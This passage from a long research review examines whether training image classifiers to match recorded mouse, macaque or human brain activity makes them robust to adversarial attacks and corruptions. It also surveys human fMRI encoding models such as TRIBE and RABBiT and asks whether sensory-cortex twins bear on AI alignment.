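| B | 0.28 | 1 | −0.8 |
| C | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1 |

Now suppose the classifier's own features give −0.28 for A and B, and −0.6 for each of the other two pairs. For each pair, Li and colleagues' penalty is

[arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_brain)]²

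where S is the similarity. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.95 counts for more than the gap between 0.10 and 0.15. The penalty is 0.33 for A and B and 0.16 for each of the other pairs, or about 0.66 in total. Training would reduce it by making the classifier's features for A and B more alike and moving both further from C.

Researchers can also add a readout to the classifier and train it to predict the neurons' responses directly. Li and colleagues argue that matching similarities constrains the network more tightly, because a readout can compensate for many differences between the network's features and the brain's. But similarity matching doesn't determine which layer of the network should resemble the brain, so they let training select among five layers. It usually selected a single early one.

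### The main experiments

Li and colleagues recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in mouse V1 while the mice viewed 5,100 greyscale photographs. They used these recordings to regularise a ResNet-18 as it learned to classify greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. At the highest level of random noise, the regularised network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network without the regularisation. Fooling the regularised network also took larger adversarial perturbations.

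*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex* (2020) describes a method that builds a model of V1 into the network instead of using a penalty. The first stage of these networks, called VOneNets, is fixed and consists of Gabor filters and simulated neural noise. This stage predicted V1 responses to textures and noise patterns better than any standard ImageNet network the researchers tested. The layers after it learn to classify images as usual.

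Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) used the direct-prediction approach in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two macaques viewing 24,075 images, then trained a VGG-19 both to classify small greyscale photographs and to predict the neurons' responses. The two tasks shared the network's early layers. They then tested the network on 14 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, that had not appeared in training. It beat an ordinary VGG-19 on nine of them, but did no better on the group of weather corruptions.

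Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) also applied neural regularisation to IT in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. They trained a network called CORnet-S to match recordings from 188 macaque IT neurons, and attacked it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image by a small step in the most damaging direction while keeping the total change within a set size.

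Mineault and colleagues collected the accuracy gains from these four studies, each measured against a network without neural data:

| Study | Neurons | Network | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2019) | About 8,000, mouse V1 | ResNet-18 | Random noise | 22.5% |
| *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex* | 102, macaque V1 | ResNet-50 | Strong PGD attack | 37.1% |
| Safarani and colleagues | 458, macaque V1 | VGG-19 | Image corruptions | 9.0% |
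| Dapello and colleagues | 188, macaque IT | CORnet-S | PGD, L∞ norm of 0.001, same kind of image as the recordings | 20.9% |
| Dapello and colleagues | 188, macaque IT | CORnet-S | PGD, L∞ norm of 0.002, new kind of photograph | 11.1% |

These gains can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests differ too much. The IT result, for example, was measured against attacks with an L∞ norm of 0.001. That is only a quarter of one step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. The result shows that the penalty moved the network in the right direction, but not that the network could withstand a realistic attack.

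Human recordings have had a smaller role so far. Safarani and colleagues cite work from 2018 that used functional MRI (fMRI) to guide a classifier's training and improved its general performance. More recently, Shao, Ren and colleagues report in a conference abstract that aligning networks with human neural representations improves adversarial robustness, and ask why. If fMRI data do help, the useful information is probably coarse, since fMRI can't resolve single neurons.

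### Does the benefit come from the brain?

Adding any penalty changes how a network learns. To credit the brain, researchers have to show that other penalties don't work as well.

Li and colleagues tried two alternatives to the mouse's similarity matrix. One was a shuffled version, which contains no information about which images look alike. The other came from a layer of an ordinary VGG-19 classifier. The table gives the median perturbation needed to fool each network.

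| Target of the penalty | L∞ norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled mouse V1 | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| VGG-19 | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse data improved robustness most, but the shuffled matrix gave about half the benefit. That half can't come from information about the images in the mouse's neural responses. In Safarani and colleagues' monkey experiment, shuffling the responses removed the benefit entirely. Networks that predicted V1 better also tended to be more robust, even after the team accounted for their accuracy on clean images. The monkey study is therefore better evidence that the responses themselves matter, although it tested corruptions and not attacks.

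*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) tested whether a simple rule could replace the brain recordings, which neither of the other studies did. Its result is the most damaging to the idea that mouse recordings are needed. The V1 similarity of two images is strongly correlated (0.83) with a much cruder measure, the cosine similarity of their pixels, so the paper replaced the V1 matrix with one computed from the pixels alone.

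Using raw pixel similarity as the target helped against noise and one kind of attack but not another. The team then simplified the target further, setting it to 1 for image pairs with a pixel similarity above 0.8, −1 for pairs below −0.8, and 0 for the rest. Networks trained with this rule were as robust as the neurally regularised ones against random noise and two kinds of attack. Even 100 images gave a meaningful benefit.

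The suggested explanation for why the rule works is that the network learns to treat very similar images as slightly altered versions of one another. An adversarial image is also a slightly altered version of another image, so a network that gives both almost the same features is harder to fool. This lesson seems to have come from mouse V1, but it can be learned from the pixels alone, without neural recordings.

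This finding is also a partial replication. Attias and colleagues, at Harvard, retrained the earlier team's predictive models using that team's code and recordings, rather than data from new animals, and found that neural regularisation did improve robustness.

The result does not necessarily hold for every visual area. Pixel similarity is a plausible stand-in for the similarity of responses in V1, but a poor one in IT, where pictures of the same object can produce similar activity even when their pixels differ greatly. The IT experiment needs its own version of this control, such as a penalty based on the similarity of object labels or of a good classifier's features.

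### Blurry vision as an explanation

The images contain many fine details that don't help a network recognise objects but that an attacker can exploit. A network that ignored these details would be more robust even if it resembled a brain in no other way.

Blurring an image removes fine detail (high *spatial frequencies*) and leaves broad shapes (low ones). Suppose a perturbation brightens every other pixel in a row by one step and darkens the rest by one step. A blur that replaces each pixel with an average over its neighbours largely cancels these changes. A perturbation that brightened the entire row by one step would survive the blur, but it would be small compared with the large, smooth differences that distinguish one object from another.

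In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on the mouse-regularised network and Safarani and colleagues' monkey network. They made hybrid images from pairs of pictures, such as a ship and a dog, combining the broad shapes of one with the fine detail of the other. Then they moved the boundary between "broad" and "fine" until the network was equally likely to choose either label. A lower boundary means the network can recognise an object from coarser information.

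The boundary, measured as a fraction of the highest frequency the image can hold, fell from 0.528 to 0.371 for the mouse-regularised network and from 0.426 to 0.376 for the monkey-regularised one. Both networks therefore shifted towards coarse information, but the mouse network shifted about three times as far and gained more robustness. The average L∞ norm of the perturbation needed to force a chosen wrong answer rose from 1.34 to 3.09 brightness steps with mouse data, and from 1.93 to 2.64 with monkey data.

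The difference between the species makes sense because mice see poorly. Li and colleagues calculate that a typical mouse V1 neuron preferred patterns with about 2.7 light-dark cycles across the height of the pictures shown to the mice. A typical monkey neuron preferred about 16.3 cycles across the smaller pictures shown to the monkeys. Training a network to match mouse V1 may therefore make it more robust partly by making it less sensitive to fine detail.

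The team then put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18, without using any neural data, and reported robustness on CIFAR-10 comparable to that of more sophisticated methods. They also found that networks made robust by other means, including adversarial training, relied more on low frequencies than ordinary networks did. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) measured individual units and found that the spatial frequency preferences in robust networks were closer to those of macaque V1 neurons than the preferences in ordinary networks were.

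But blur can't be the whole explanation. Too much blur removes information the network needs. On ImageNet, whose photographs are larger, how much low-frequency information a network used predicted its robustness less accurately. The monkey network did shift towards low frequencies, but only slightly.

Safarani and colleagues took a noisy picture and searched for a low-contrast image that would produce nearly the same activity in the network's shared layers. Because contrast was limited, the search concentrated it where the network was most sensitive. For the monkey-trained network, the reconstructed images emphasised edges and the main object. Even when the team gave the noisy picture the same mix of frequencies as the reconstruction, it had more background noise and weaker edges than the reconstruction. They stress that this evidence is correlational, so the emphasis on objects may accompany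 the robustness without causing it.

Evidence from human vision also counts against the blur explanation. Shao and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that people recognise objects using a narrow range of spatial frequencies, rather than low frequencies in general. So if aligning a network with human cortex makes it robust, a general preference for blurry shapes may not be the reason.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

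A weak attack can make almost any defence look good. Researchers therefore prefer to test a defence with *adaptive* attacks, which they design specifically against it.

In 2019, Li and colleagues had full access to each network, ran several attacks with many settings, and kept the smallest perturbation that fooled the network for each image. In 2023, they again combined several attacks and found that the mouse-regularised network was harder to fool. Weak attacks are therefore unlikely to explain these results.

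Attias and colleagues, however, found that neither the neurally regularised network nor the pixel-regularised one resisted a simple attack called SimBA better than an ordinary network did. SimBA changes one pixel or one frequency component at a time and keeps each change that lowers the network's confidence in the right answer. It is a *black-box* attack, meaning that the attacker cannot see inside the target network. Attias and colleagues' other attacks were also black-box, so their pixel method still needs a test against an attacker who can see inside the network.

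Much of VOneNets' apparent robustness to white-box attacks comes from their simulated neural noise. The noise changes the network's gradients each time the attacker computes them, so an attack may fail because the gradients are unreliable, even though a small damaging perturbation exists. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many random draws before each step.

Li and colleagues (2023) leave noisy networks out of their comparison for this reason, noting that similar defences have failed under such averaging. They don't show that VOneNets fail this way. Even so, the 37.1% in the table combines the effects of V1-like filters and random noise, and only the filters are a representation that someone could learn from cortex and build into another system.

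### What a perfect recording might achieve

Recordings from a real brain are noisy and incomplete, so if training a network to match them doesn't make it robust, that could mean either that the approach is wrong or that the data aren't good enough. Mineault and colleagues separated these possibilities by replacing the brain with an artificial network that they could measure perfectly.

They first used adversarial training to make a small *teacher* network robust on MNIST-1D, a toy dataset of artificial one-dimensional signals. They then trained *student* networks on unperturbed examples. Some students learned only from the teacher's labels. Others also had to match the teacher's similarity matrix at three internal layers, much as a neurally regularised network matches the brain's. The table gives the accuracy under attack of students trained on the smallest training set.

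| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's internal similarities | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

A student network can become more robust by copying a robust teacher network's activity on ordinary images, without training on adversarial ones. Matching the teacher's internal layers pushes the student to solve the task the way the teacher does, not just reach the same answers. This matching closed 17 points of the 23-point gap between ordinary and adversarial training.

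Combining the two methods raised accuracy by at most one percentage point over adversarial training alone. The team estimated that gaining that point through adversarial training could require about twice as much computing. But the combined method would need extremely good recordings to achieve this gain.

The experiment gave neural regularisation three advantages that a neuroscientist doesn't have. The team could record every unit in the teacher, knew which teacher layer to match with each student layer, and could generate as much data as they wanted. But the teacher got its robustness from adversarial training, so there was little reason to expect its students to do much better than adversarially trained networks. Matching a brain with a better solution might make networks more robust. It is uncertain whether cortex has one, since Guo and colleagues found single IT sites about as sensitive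 as units in adversarially trained networks.

Mineault and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and added noise to the teacher's activity. The benefit shrank as they added more noise, and eventually disappeared. This result is probably the best argument for using a digital twin.

### A twin as a noise filter

Independent noise makes the neural responses to two images look less similar than they are. Suppose the true similarity is 0.8, but the stimulus accounts for only 28.5% of the variance in single responses, the average in Cadena and colleagues' V1 recordings. The similarity measured from one showing of each image will then be about 0.8 × 0.285, or 0.23. In practice, arousal and movement also affect many neurons together, which can make the responses to unrelated images look similar.

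Showing every picture many times would average out the random noise in the recordings, but would leave time for far fewer pictures. Li and colleagues instead trained a small twin on the mouse recordings and calculated the similarities from its predictions, which don't contain that noise.

In a check on 100 pictures that the mice had seen ten times each, similarities computed from single showings correlated at only 0.39 with those averaged over repeats, while similarities computed from the twin's predictions correlated at 0.73. Regularising the network with the raw recordings did not increase its robustness to noise as much as regularising it with the twin's predictions.

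Safarani and colleagues also used a twin to predict V1 responses to all the pictures in the classifier's training set, most of which the monkeys had never seen. Without a twin, the network could have learned only from neural responses to the pictures shown in the laboratory.

The twin could also be a source of error. When researchers regularise a network with a twin's predictions, some of what the network learns may come from the twin's design and not from the brain. A three-layer convolutional network tends to produce smooth features even before it is trained on mouse data. A useful control would be to regularise the classifier with an untrained twin of the same design. If that gave most of the benefit, the recordings would account for little of it.

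A twin fitted only to clean photographs can also mispredict responses to perturbed ones, so Mineault and colleagues recommend training twins on responses to adversarial images too.

### Adversarial training is still far ahead

Most of these studies compare a neurally regularised network only with an undefended one, but Li and colleagues also compare theirs directly with an adversarially trained network. The median L∞ perturbation that fooled their network was 0.87 brightness steps, compared with 0.64 for the undefended network and 7.4 for a well-known adversarially trained network. Regularising with mouse data increased the required perturbation by about a third, while adversarial training increased it more than elevenfold.

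Neural regularisation has two points in its favour. It isn't aimed at any one attack, and it improved both L∞ and L2 robustness. Adversarial training tends to protect best against the kind of perturbation used in training, so a network trained against L∞ attacks may do much worse against other kinds. Neural regularisation also takes little compute, since it roughly doubled the training time of a small network. But a strong defence against the likely attacks is more useful than a modest defence against many, and developers can train against several kinds of attack.

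The comparison would probably be less favourable to the cortex-matched network today, because its adversarial training method dates from about 2018 and researchers have since improved on that method with far more data and computing. According to Mineault and colleagues, adversarial training combined with massive data augmentation was still the most successful defence in 2024.

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex* claims that VOneNets compete with the best defences of 2020, but on a combined score for attacks and common corruptions. Attias and colleagues compared their pixel method with three robust networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and all three did better on corruptions. Since the pixel method performs much like neural regularisation, this is indirect evidence that neural regularisation would also have done worse than these networks.

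Safarani and colleagues' network did better in a comparison with a more limited network. They trained the early layers of another VGG-19 on the corrupted images, then froze those layers and retrained the rest on clean images. The monkey-trained network was often nearly as robust, although it was never trained on corrupted images. This is the most encouraging result for the out-of-distribution half of the safety argument. But they deliberately limited the second network to make the comparison fair, because only the early layers of the monkey-trained network learned from the monkey data.

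### More brain-like does not always mean more robust

If robustness came from resembling the brain, we would expect the most robust networks to be the most brain-like. Recent evidence is mixed. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT, using a measure of how closely two systems agree, image by image, in sorting pictures into categories. The adversarially trained networks had become less like ordinary networks, but they were no closer to the monkeys than ordinary networks were.

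This conflicts with some other comparisons, including Ren and Bashivan's finding that most adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 predicted V4 responses better than the ordinary version. The two studies differ in that Ren and Bashivan's readout can pick out whichever features help predict a neuron, while the other study's measure depends on the features that separate the categories. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which examines whether more human-like models are more secure, also finds that the link depends on how alignment is measured, with specific kinds of alignment closely tied to robustness.

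A developer who wants robustness therefore can't just maximise a general score for similarity to the brain. Someone has to identify which properties of cortical activity matter. In 2019, Li and colleagues called this the most important open question. For mouse V1, the answer so far appears to be smoothness and a preference for coarse detail, and neither requires further recordings.

### Training on neural data alone

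In all these experiments, the network also learned from image labels. Mineault and colleagues found in 2024 that no one had tested a network trained only to imitate neural data at scale. No such test seems to have been published since, even though large twins with cores learned entirely from recordings now exist.

The closest evidence comes from models of human visual cortex. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, a conference abstract, describes models that predict fMRI responses in high-level visual areas. All of the models predicted responses to new photographs well, with correlations above 0.46, but perturbations of at most 3/255 often changed their predictions greatly.

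These models started from existing artificial networks, though, and could have inherited their fragility. A core trained only on neural responses might behave differently. Researchers could test this by freezing the core of a mouse twin, training a simple classifier on its features, and running adversarial attacks on the combined network. A fair comparison would need two more networks of the same design, one trained on the same films without neural data and one trained adversarially.

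## Can a twin of human cortex be built?

Models can now predict activity across most of the human cortex while someone watches a film or listens to a story, but each prediction is of the average activity of thousands or even millions of neurons. A digital twin in the strict sense predicts the activity of individual neurons, so these human models are encoding models rather than twins. Researchers don't have human recordings comparable to those that made the mouse twins possible.

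### What researchers can measure in people

Most of the data come from functional MRI (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, extra blood flows in. This response is slow, peaking about five seconds after a picture appears, and the scanner typically takes a measurement every second or two. The macaque V4 twins, by contrast, predict spikes in a window of a tenth of a second.

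| Signal | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | Tens of thousands of neurons per voxel (one point in the scan) | Seconds |
| EEG and MEG | Electric or magnetic fields outside the head | Large, overlapping patches | Milliseconds |
| Intracranial electrodes | Voltage on or inside the brain | Small patches at a few sites | Milliseconds |
| Single-neuron recordings | Spikes | Individual cells, but very few | Milliseconds |

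Intracranial recordings are the human data closest to what researchers collect from animals. Surgeons implant electrodes in some patients for medical reasons, for example to find where epileptic seizures begin, and these patients may agree to watch films or listen to speech during the recordings. But doctors choose the sites to suit the patient's treatment, so the electrodes can miss the areas neuroscientists most want to model.

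Mineault and colleagues note that researchers rarely make electrical recordings from human visual cortex, though work on visual prostheses may change this. They are more hopeful about human auditory cortex, because companies and laboratories are developing implants that restore speech, and this work could soon produce enough recordings to build a twin directly.

Zanichelli and colleagues consider fMRI and EEG too coarse for brain emulation because neither can resolve single neurons or spikes. Modeling sensory cortex is a more modest goal, so coarse data could still be enough for some purposes.

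### TRIBE and the Algonauts challenge

The Algonauts 2025 challenge was a public competition to predict fMRI responses to films. The training data came from four people, each scanned for over 80 hours while watching the sitcom *Friends* and several films. Meta's entry, TRIBE, beat more than 260 other teams.

The model in *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) takes its features from three existing AI models. One processes the transcript, one the soundtrack and one the last four seconds of video. A transformer combines their features over time, and a separate readout for each person turns the result into one prediction for each of 1,000 brain regions, called *parcels*. A parcel contains hundreds of voxels, so each prediction covers millions of neurons.

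On a new season of *Friends*, TRIBE's predictions correlated at 0.32 with the recorded responses, averaged over parcels and people. On six films chosen to differ from the training set, the average fell to 0.21, with individual films ranging from 0.26 for *Pulp Fiction* to 0.17 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film. Squaring the two overall averages suggests that the model explained less than half as much variance on the unfamiliar films, though noise may also have differed between films. The correlation for a lower-placed entry, described in *The ISLab Solution to the Algonauts Challenge 2025* (2025), fell from 0.27 to 0.16.

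These correlations are low partly because fMRI is noisy. Each person had watched two of the films twice, which let the TRIBE team correct for noise, and the corrected correlation averaged 0.54. The team describes this as 54% of the explainable variance, but squaring the correlation gives about 29%. The figure for the mouse twins, which predict single neurons, is 42% to 58%.

TRIBE did best in areas that process sound and language, where it came close to the noise limit. Its average correlation on validation data was 0.31 with all three kinds of input and 0.25 with video alone. But in the primary visual cortex, the video-only version did better than the full model. This is a weakness for the safety proposal, which is mainly about vision.

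### Predicting people the model has never seen

TRIBE needed many hours of scans from each person. Its successor, TRIBE v2, can predict responses in people it has no scans from. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) reports using over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, but its list of datasets shows that the main training set covered only 25 of them and about 450 hours. Scans from the other 695 were used to test the model, or to test how well it adapts to an individual.

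For new people, TRIBE v2 predicts the *group average*, which is the mean brain response of everyone who saw the same film. It doesn't need any scans of them to do this. Its best result was on 176 people scanned with an unusually powerful magnet, where its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average. The median participant's own scan correlated only about half as well with the group.

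A model can predict the group average better than one person's scan does, because a single scan contains a lot of noise and personal variation that averaging removes. Suppose a person's scan has a correlation of 0.2 with the group average, and the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with that average. The model then explains 16% of the variation in the group average. If it captures nothing specific to that person, its correlation with their scan will be only 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08.

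TRIBE v2 can also adapt to an individual. After the team fine-tuned it on at most an hour of a new person's scans, it predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a simple linear model trained on the same person alone.

A smaller model needs even less data. Moussa and Toneva (2026), in *RABBiT*, trained a model of responses to speech on six people who had each watched about 39 hours of *Friends* in the scanner. The model receives only the soundtrack. It splits the response of each brain region into a part that people share and a part that varies between them:

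ŷ = π(z)Φ + ρ(z)Δ

Here z is the model's summary of the recent speech for that region, and ŷ is the predicted response at every point in the region. Φ is a set of 100 response patterns common to everyone, and π(z) sets how strongly each one appears at that moment. Δ is a set of 15 patterns for each individual, and ρ(z) sets their strengths. For someone who has never been scanned, the model replaces Δ with its average over the six training participants.

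Moussa and Toneva tested RABBiT on recordings of people listening to stories. They report 324 listeners, but an appendix counts each pairing of a listener with a story, so there may have been fewer people. RABBiT was again predicting the group's average response. In a frontal region that includes Broca's area, a classic language area, the average correlation between prediction and response was 0.19, while a single listener's response correlated at 0.10 with the average of the others.

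RABBiT also predicted the group average better than TRIBE v2 in auditory and temporal areas, although it is about 80 times smaller. The two were about equal in the frontal language areas, and TRIBE v2 did better in one region near the back of the brain. TRIBE v2 ran without video in this comparison, so the result doesn't show that RABBiT's design is better for films.

Five minutes of scans from a new listener were enough to improve RABBiT's predictions for that person. Adapting the model to the listener changes only about 115,000 parameters, compared with roughly 200 million in a standard linear model for one person. Most of the improvement was in the higher language areas, where people differ most.

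RABBiT also learned more from brain data than the fine-tuned vision models in Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf's comparison. When Moussa and Toneva used the borrowed speech model without tuning it on the scans, accuracy fell to about 60% of its full level. But adding 63 hours of scans from six people listening to a different set of stories lowered the average correlation on new stories from 0.117 to 0.108. TRIBE v2's accuracy kept rising as the team added more hours per person from the same dataset. Whether pooling human scans helps therefore seems to depend on how well the datasets match.

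### Good predictions without a map of the visual field

Wang and colleagues' mouse twin recovered a map of the visual field from responses to film alone. People have a similar map, in which each half of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) tested whether TRIBE v2 had learned the human map.

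He gave the model the stimuli that researchers use to find these maps in people, such as flickering checkerboards that fill one half of the screen or rotate around its centre. He then analysed its predictions as if they were real scans. He had first tested the analysis on two artificial models, one with a known map and one with none. It found the map in the first and no left-right map in the second.

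TRIBE v2 had no such map. Showing the checkerboard on the left or right made almost no difference to which side of V1 responded (an effect size of 0.05, compared with 2.73 in the artificial model with a map). The preferred angles of points in visual cortex were also unrelated to the standard human map (a correlation of −0.02). A weak preference for the centre or edge of the screen appeared in only some versions of the test.

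The likely cause is that TRIBE, to save memory, averages its video features over the entire frame, which discards most of the information about where things are. The original TRIBE team had warned that this would probably hurt predictions in early visual areas.

The auditory cortex has a similar map, in which different parts respond most strongly to different pitches. Strawa played tones spanning five octaves to the model and found the pitch that produced the strongest response at each point in its auditory cortex. The middle half of these pitches spanned only 0.14 octaves. Averaging the video can't explain this narrow range. Strawa suggests that the training audio, mostly speech and film sound, may be part of the reason.

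The model did well on motion. Of the 1% of cortical points that responded most selectively to moving dots, 22% lay in the area known to specialise in motion, which makes up only 0.42% of the cortex. Oddly, though, this share fell to 11% when Strawa removed the videos' silent soundtrack.

This is one unreplicated preprint about one model, but its main visual result is what we would expect from the model's design. That result also limits what TRIBE v2 can contribute to work on robust vision, because a model that cannot tell the left half of an image from the right is a poor guide to how early visual cortex would respond to small, precisely placed changes in pixels.

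### Testing the models in the scanner

The TRIBE v2 team ran several classic brain-imaging experiments on the model. In one, they showed it pictures for one second each and compared the predicted responses to faces, places, bodies and written words. The model identified the areas known to specialise in each category. It also predicted stronger responses to sentences than to lists of words on the left side of the brain.

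For these tests, the team compared the predictions with existing scans to check whether the model reproduces well-known findings, using ordinary pictures and sentences. This is an easier test than an inception loop, which would need new stimuli and new scans.

Researchers have optimised images to activate chosen regions of the human brain, and they have also run closed-loop tests with language. Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used an encoding model to find sentences predicted to drive or suppress activity in the language network, and brain scans showed that the sentences had those effects.

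These experiments show that human encoding models can guide the choice of stimuli. But, as with the electrode arrays in monkeys, raising an average response is much easier than controlling particular neurons. fMRI also can't show whether the stimulus excited the intended neurons.

The models are harder to use when a person is doing a task. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) tested TRIBE v2 against an earlier experiment on charts and other visualisations. The predictions matched the real scans best in visual areas. However, the model has no natural way to receive task instructions, so it can't represent the difference between glancing at a chart and searching it for a number. The TRIBE v2 team acknowledge the broader problem that their model treats the brain as a passive observer.

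### Why a good fMRI score reveals little about mechanism

A patch of cortex can work in very different ways and still produce the same fMRI signal. Suppose a voxel contains 20,000 neurons, half of which fire 10 spikes for vertical stripes and none for horizontal ones, while the other half do the reverse. The average is 5 spikes per neuron whichever stripes the person sees. If every neuron instead fired 5 spikes for either orientation, the average would be the same, so the scanner would record about the same signal.

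Yet only the first patch can distinguish vertical from horizontal. Real voxels are rarely so evenly balanced, so fMRI retains some of this information but loses much of the detail. A model that fits the voxel perfectly might have the internal features of either patch.

Timing creates a similar problem. If feedback corrects early visual errors within a fraction of a second, fMRI adds the early response and the correction together. A network without feedback might then fit the scans as well as one with it.

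Mineault and colleagues point out that different networks fit human fMRI about equally well, and Conwell and colleagues (2024) found the same when they compared many models of vision. The Algonauts results are similar. The top five teams scored between 0.206 and 0.215, and the papers listed in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (2025) include one on an ensemble of recurrent networks and another on a sequence-to-sequence transformer. If such different designs perform almost equally well, a high score is weak evidence that the brain works like any one of them.

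Lima and colleagues' eight twins showed that mouse twins have this problem too, but researchers can record more from the mouse to choose between them. With fMRI, more hours of scanning would reduce the noise without separating the neurons inside a voxel, so even a perfect score would leave the question open. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) similarly notes that models like TRIBE v2 are useful predictive complements to mechanistic models, but don't directly explain how receptors, connections or the balance of excitation and inhibition produce the activity.

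Better stimuli, such as slightly perturbed photographs, could rule out some of the candidate models. Researchers could show people in the scanner the images on which the models disagree most, then discard the models that make the wrong predictions. This couldn't distinguish between models that differ only in what happens inside a voxel.

### From macaque neurons to human scans

Mineault and colleagues suggest that one route could be to train a model on recordings from macaque neurons, then fine-tune it on non-invasive human data. They consider this more feasible than training on fMRI alone, but they don't demonstrate it.

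In the simplest version, researchers would train a core on recordings from macaque visual cortex, keep it fixed, and fit a new readout to human scans. The monkey data would supply the detail that fMRI loses. In the striped example, a core trained on macaque neurons might have separate features for vertical and horizontal stripes, and the readout would add them together to match the voxel's response.

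Human scans can't confirm the model's account of individual neurons. If human neurons combined the two orientations in some other way, the voxel might look the same and the model would still fit. That account would come from monkey data, so it would be right about people only where the two species process images alike.

The macaque and human visual systems are alike in many ways, so vision researchers have used macaques as stand-ins for people for decades. But Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that the two species differ in their visual representations and brain organisation. The differences are larger for hearing, which in humans is greatly expanded and specialised for language. A macaque core might be a useful starting point for a model of human hearing, but it couldn't supply the features people use to understand sentences.

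The route also faces a practical obstacle, because it depends on a good macaque core and the V4 twin in *Letting the neural code speak* takes its core from an image classifier. Fine-tuning that twin on human scans would mostly test how well a classifier predicts human fMRI, which researchers can test without monkey data. The route therefore needs much larger recordings from the later visual areas of macaques.

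With such recordings, researchers could fairly compare two cores of the same design, one trained on macaque neurons and the other on image labels. They would fit both to the same human scans and test them on unusual images. If the macaque core did clearly better, the monkey data would be adding information that also applies to people. If the two did equally well, the extra effort of using monkey data would be hard to justify.

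### Which safety uses need human data?

Predicting what a person will perceive requires human data of some kind. Mineault and colleagues argue that AI agents will have to simulate how people react to what they see and hear, and a model of monkey vision can't do this for speech, reading or anything else that only people do. These data can be behavioural. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo designed images that changed what people reported seeing, using artificial networks and people's answers, with no brain scans. A human encoding model would have to predict such answers better than a model trained on behaviour alone, and predicting fMRI accurately doesn't show that it can.

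Making artificial vision more robust doesn't obviously need human recordings. If monkeys recognise objects about as robustly as people, macaque neurons are a better source of data because researchers can record them individually. Human data would matter for systems that process language, or for vision if people turned out to be much more robust than monkeys.

For now, experiments on how cortex achieves robustness are best done in animals, because researchers need to record individual neurons, change their activity and, ideally, trace their connections. Using a twin to check interpretability methods is also best done in animals for now, because researchers have to compare a claim about a single unit with a single neuron.

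The most ambitious plans for human models have goals other than AI safety. In Weiler's interview, Dan Yamins describes a proposed model trained on high-resolution MRI and MEG, which would add the timing that MRI lacks. Volunteers would look at pictures, listen to sounds, remember things and move their arms. He hopes researchers could use the model to design treatments for conditions such as depression, for example by working out where to aim a magnetic pulse.

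Yamins also responds to privacy concerns, saying that the model would capture what people's brains have in common, not any one person's memories, and that copying an individual is well beyond current abilities. RABBiT does adapt to individuals from a few minutes of scans, by learning how their brain's response to speech differs from the average. A more detailed personal model might reveal something its subject would rather keep private, depending on what researchers record and how much of it the model retains.

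## Do sensory twins address motivation, values or other central safety problems?

The main objection to sensory twins as a safety tool is that visual cortex mainly represents what is there, not what someone wants to do about it. Much of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, concerns a system's goals. For example, a pickpocket and a police officer watching the same crowd may both notice an open handbag. A perfect twin of either one's visual cortex would predict how each neuron responds to the bag, but not whether that person is about to steal from it.

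A simple model of an agent separates these two things. The agent estimates its situation, predicts the outcome of each action, and takes the action whose outcome it values most:

a* = argmax U(outcome(ŝ, a))

Here ŝ is the agent's estimate of the situation, a is a possible action, U is a score for each outcome, and argmax picks the action with the highest score. The pickpocket and the officer have the same ŝ but a different U. A sensory twin could help developers improve ŝ. But if U gives the wrong outcomes high scores, a better ŝ helps the agent bring them about.

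### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, has a theory of the brain that makes the objection more specific. Mineault and colleagues summarise it from his series of blog posts. He divides the brain into two systems:

- The *learning subsystem* includes the neocortex, the cerebellum, and parts of the striatum and amygdala. It learns from scratch during an animal's life, and Byrnes estimates that it makes up about 96% of the brain.
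- The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are largely fixed by the genome. They supply innate drives, such as hunger, and send the learning subsystem the reward signals that train it.

Visual cortex belongs to the learning subsystem, so on Byrnes's view even a perfect model of V4 would not capture the source of an animal's motives. He also argues that the adult learning subsystem is too complicated to understand directly. He would rather researchers work out the steering circuits behind human social instincts, edit them, and build the result into AI. The roadmap calls his proposal a valuable synthesis but doesn't evaluate it separately because it overlaps with other proposals.

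Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay sympathetic to Byrnes, argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but know much less about which training signals to use. It also points out that the steering subsystem has its own visual system. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, quickly detects motion, faces and threats using mostly innate circuits. A twin of visual cortex therefore leaves out even the part of vision most closely tied to innate drives.

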